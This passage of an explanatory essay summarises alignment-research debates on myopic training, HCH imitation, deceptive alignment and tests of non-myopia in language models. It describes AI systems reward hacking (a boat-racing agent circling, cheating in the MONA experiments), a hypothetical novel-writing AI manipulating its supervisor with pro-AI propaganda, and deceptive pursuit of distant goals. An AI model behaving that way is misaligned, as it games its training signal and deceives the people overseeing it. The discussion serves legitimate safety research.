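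Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted this equivalence when feedback is perfect. Shah, Ngo and Hubinger also agreed that myopic training doesn't necessarily produce myopic cognition. Shah defended myopic training for cases where feedback is imperfect. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic strategy score best, but a small error in approval probably won't. His example was a program that was supposed to race a boat but learned to go around in circles because that earned more reward. A person approving each action wouldn't have approved the circling.

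Shah replied to the objection about cost that someone has to predict an action's long-term effects, because nobody can wait a hundred years to reward it. This is a good reply for the Mars forecast. Ngo conceded that feedback on plans lasting decades would have to rely on predictions, and that the objection applies less to systems that only propose ideas. The objection is much stronger for a system that acts in the world and gets results within hours.

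Hubinger was defending myopia under different definitions, one of which counts training as myopic if no human looks at the model's output when evaluating it. Shah pointed out that most deep reinforcement learning would then be myopic, since a program computes the reward. Hubinger's example was *imitative amplification*, in which a person answers a question with help from copies of the model, and training moves the model's answer closer to the person's. Because the person never evaluates the model's answer, the model gains nothing by making that answer manipulative. The panel provides the same protection by writing down its probability before anyone unseals the forecast. Ngo called imitative amplification a reasonable exception, but didn't expect it to compete with other ways of training AI.

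So Ngo and Hubinger were partly arguing about different training methods. Ngo and Shah still disagreed after settling what they meant. Ngo imagined a system that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill the book with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book, is swayed by the propaganda and approves the paragraph. A supervisor that couldn't predict the book in that much detail wouldn't be swayed, but it also couldn't reward useful plans that depend on details, such as making the right bolts months before a rocket needs them. Shah answered that a supervisor doesn't have to judge every action by its consequences, and that methods such as debate could make the supervisor more capable than the system it oversees.

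They also disagreed about how errors add up. Alex Turner, another researcher in the discussion, thought a dangerous strategy would need many separate approval judgements to fit together by mistake. Ngo replied that the judgements aren't separate if the supervisor makes all of them with the same goal in mind. For example, a panel that wrongly trusts one rocket company's figures will approve every step of a forecast that relies on them. Abram Demski suggested defining myopic training as training in which small errors in the feedback are unlikely to cause huge errors in the outcome. Training could meet this standard despite independent mistakes, but not if one mistake could spread through many later judgements.

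The MONA experiments partly support both sides. Separate rewards prevented cheating when the approval was sound, as Shah would expect. They did not prevent it when the approval depended on how a copy of the model responded to a loan summary, which is close to what Ngo feared. A more direct experiment would train two forecasters using a panel with a known bias, one on the panel's approval of each step and the other on its mark for the final answer. Comparing how much the bias harmed each forecaster would test Shah's claim about errors without anyone having to decide which forecaster was myopic.

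### Can a myopic system solve a long-range problem?

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (evhub, 2021) outlined a plan for aligning systems built with existing machine-learning methods. The first step is to describe a simple class of agents that could do everything people want from powerful AI but would never act deceptively. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this step to belling the cat, which is easy to propose but hard to do. A useful AI might have to design a molecule-scale machine that works as intended for hours or days, and Yudkowsky argued that such work is far-sighted, whatever the AI's components are like.

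Hubinger illustrated the plan with *HCH*, an idealized person who answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. A myopic system would try to output whatever HCH would output. If HCH would design the machine by reasoning about the next few days, the system would do the same, but only to match HCH's answer, not to bring about that answer's effects.

The commenter TekhneMakre described Yudkowsky's view as a kind of conservation law, and Yudkowsky endorsed the description. On this view, if a system's plans succeed in producing specific distant consequences, something in the system must have reasoned about those consequences. John Wentworth guessed Yudkowsky would say that Hubinger's example moves the far-sighted reasoning into HCH, which is then either the dangerous part or, more realistically, too weak for the job. The commenter dxu compared moving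 the reasoning in this way to adding gears to a perpetual motion machine, which makes the impossible part harder to find but doesn't remove it.

Hubinger thought HCH was safe but probably too weak, and proposed replacing it with more powerful objectives. He agreed that a system imitating something deceptive would be deceptive, so developers should train systems to imitate something that isn't. Developers couldn't run HCH itself instead of training a system to imitate it, because HCH would need far too many copies of a human. When asked how a system that reasons about distant consequences could still be myopic, Hubinger answered that it was myopic in the sense of being non-deceptive, and that no other sense of the word mattered.

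Substituting those meanings removes part of the dispute. Both sides agree that a system must be able to reason about distant consequences to design the machine, and that a system can reason this way even when its training rewards only the current answer. They still disagree about whether a system that reasons this well is likely to be non-deceptive.

TekhneMakre distinguished between myopia in a system's training, objective, behaviour, thought and values. TekhneMakre argued that a system whose objective or behaviour is far-sighted will by default think about the distant future, then develop goals for it, and then almost certainly deceive. Hubinger accepted that a system that can understand distant consequences might come to pursue them by default, but denied that it had to. They therefore disagree about how unusual the exceptions are and whether training can find one. A developer could get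 some evidence by training a series of forecasters on thirty-year questions and checking whether the more accurate ones were also more willing to accept a worse score now for a better one later. If accuracy rose and this willingness didn't, that would count against TekhneMakre's claim about what happens by default, at least for forecasting.

Yudkowsky and Hubinger also disagree about copying errors. Edouard Harris, another commenter, restated the plan as copying Bob, a smart and trustworthy person, and running the copy a million times faster. Yudkowsky replied that accurate copies would come many years too late, and that imperfect ones doing vast amounts of work would kill people. Hubinger agreed that this was a problem for a model that merely behaved like Bob, but he wanted one whose goal was to imitate Bob. He cited LCDT as evidence that such an imitator was possible. Joe Collman doubted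 this because LCDT treats other agents' behaviour as fixed. A simulation of HCH contains agents, so he argued that the imitator couldn't work out how to adjust its own simulation.

A forecaster could face an easy or a hard version of this problem. Suppose engineers write ten plans for settling Mars and someone asks the forecaster which will succeed by 2060. It can give a probability for each, much as Scientist AI would, and leave the choice to people. It has to reason about the next three decades, but the engineers have already designed the plans.

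Suppose someone instead asks the forecaster to write the plan most likely to succeed. It has to search a huge number of possible plans for one that scores well, and the plan it picks might meet the definition of a settlement by stranding six people. The forecaster could produce that plan without deceiving anyone or wanting anything to happen on Mars. Yudkowsky's point that the work is far-sighted applies much more strongly here than to the ten written plans, and Hubinger's guarantee against deception wouldn't be enough to prevent such a plan.

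If the forecaster accurately imitated the plan that HCH would write, its plan would be as safe as HCH's judgement. This moves the danger to HCH's judgement, as Wentworth suggested, but that could still be progress. Myopic imitation can't make an unsafe ideal safe. On Steven Byrnes's reading of Hubinger, its purpose is to turn a safe ideal into a trained model without adding new dangers.

### Is a model that steers a dialogue non-myopic?

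In 2022 Evan R. Murphy and Megan Kinniment tried to test language models for non-myopia. They asked models to choose at random between two answers, labelled A and B, one offensive or false and the other harmless. They looked only at how likely the model was to begin its response with each letter. They reasoned that because the letters themselves are neutral, a model that avoided the letter for the offensive or false answer must be anticipating the words that would follow it.

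Across more than 1,000 prompts, three of four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, leaned towards the harmless answer. The original GPT-3 models stayed close to 50%, as did the InstructGPT models when both answers were harmless or both offensive. The prompts combined only about 32 pairs of answers with about 25 templates, so Murphy and Kinniment warned that their error bars might be too narrow. They later realized that a model could avoid the letter A just because it appeared next to offensive text in the prompt. They planned a second test comparing prompts that the model could answer with a letter to prompts where it would probably have to repeat the whole answer. A stronger lean towards the harmless answer in the second group would be better evidence that the model was looking ahead.

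Many of the objections used other definitions. The writer Gwern suggested a simpler test. A model that writes "The animal in the cage is" has to choose "a" or "an" before naming the animal. After a description of a tiger, GPT-3 preferred "a". After one of an orangutan, it was split 55 to 45, perhaps because many people write "a orangutan". Gwern considered a model non-myopic if it inferred later words at all. Kinniment replied that a model can infer later words solely to get the next one right, and that their own definition required it to accept a worse prediction now for a better total later. Another commenter's definition required a model to seek benefits in future episodes, which the experiment didn't test.

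Substituting these definitions removes most of the conflict, as it does for the chess model that looks ahead only to predict the next move. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that "next-token predictor" can describe what a model is trained to do without describing how it thinks. It also argues that, at the level where the phrase fits an AI, people are predictors of their next sensation.

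A different objection was mathematical. Under a proper loss, the best prediction of the next word is its true probability given the words so far. The best prediction of the next two words is their true joint probability, which is

P(x₁, x₂) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁).

A model that gives each word its correct probability also gives the best prediction of the pair, so it can't reduce its total loss by predicting one word less accurately to improve on the other. Suppose half of all texts begin with A, followed by one of four equally likely words, and half begin with B, always followed by the same word. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, a model that gives A and B 50% each has an average loss of 0.69 on the first word. A model that gives B 90%, because B is easier to continue, has an average loss of 1.20 on the first word. Its loss on the second word doesn't improve,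 because its prediction doesn't change which word the text begins with.

This argument assumes a fixed text and a model with enough capacity to predict every word as well as possible. GPT-2 lacked that capacity and predicted the current fragment of text slightly less accurately because it had to use some of its computation for later ones. The argument also fails if the model writes the text itself and gets a reward for the whole answer, because its first word then affects what it has to write next. The commenter who made the objection doubted that "non-myopic" would be a useful description even then, since a model can depart from honest probabilities in many ways.

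The way these models were trained makes the result harder to interpret. Murphy and Kinniment noted that OpenAI had trained most of them by imitation, on answers written by people and on model-written answers that human reviewers had given a top rating. Suppose 50 of 100 dialogues begin with A and 50 with B, and reviewers keep five of the first group and 45 of the second. A model that predicts the remaining dialogues accurately will give A a probability of 10%, so it steers away from A without losing any accuracy. Filtered training text could therefore explain the steering in the experiment.

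A commenter also pointed out that a model would steer if its prompt described a conversation with an AI that never says anything offensive. Murphy accepted this and said that evidence of non-myopia would have to come from prompts without such a description. The same difficulty of separating a model's own behaviour from that of a character it is simulating comes up in the discussion of *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*. One suggestion there is to look for behaviour that appears across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. If a forecaster favoured Mars settlement whether it wrote as an engineer, a sceptic or an accountant, the bias would be more likely to be its own, though it could also have learned the bias from text in which all kinds of speakers favour settlement.

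Some critics questioned whether within-answer myopia matters. A developer can make a model look ahead within a sentence with beam search, a standard procedure that keeps several possible continuations and picks the best complete one. One commenter found it hard to believe that using beam search would affect whether the model was aligned. Another, concerned mainly with the risk of deceptive alignment, doubted that this kind of myopia was among the five most important factors. Murphy and Kinniment also proposed testing whether a model would make one answer worse to improve its score on another, though they would have been very surprised to find this in versions of GPT-3.
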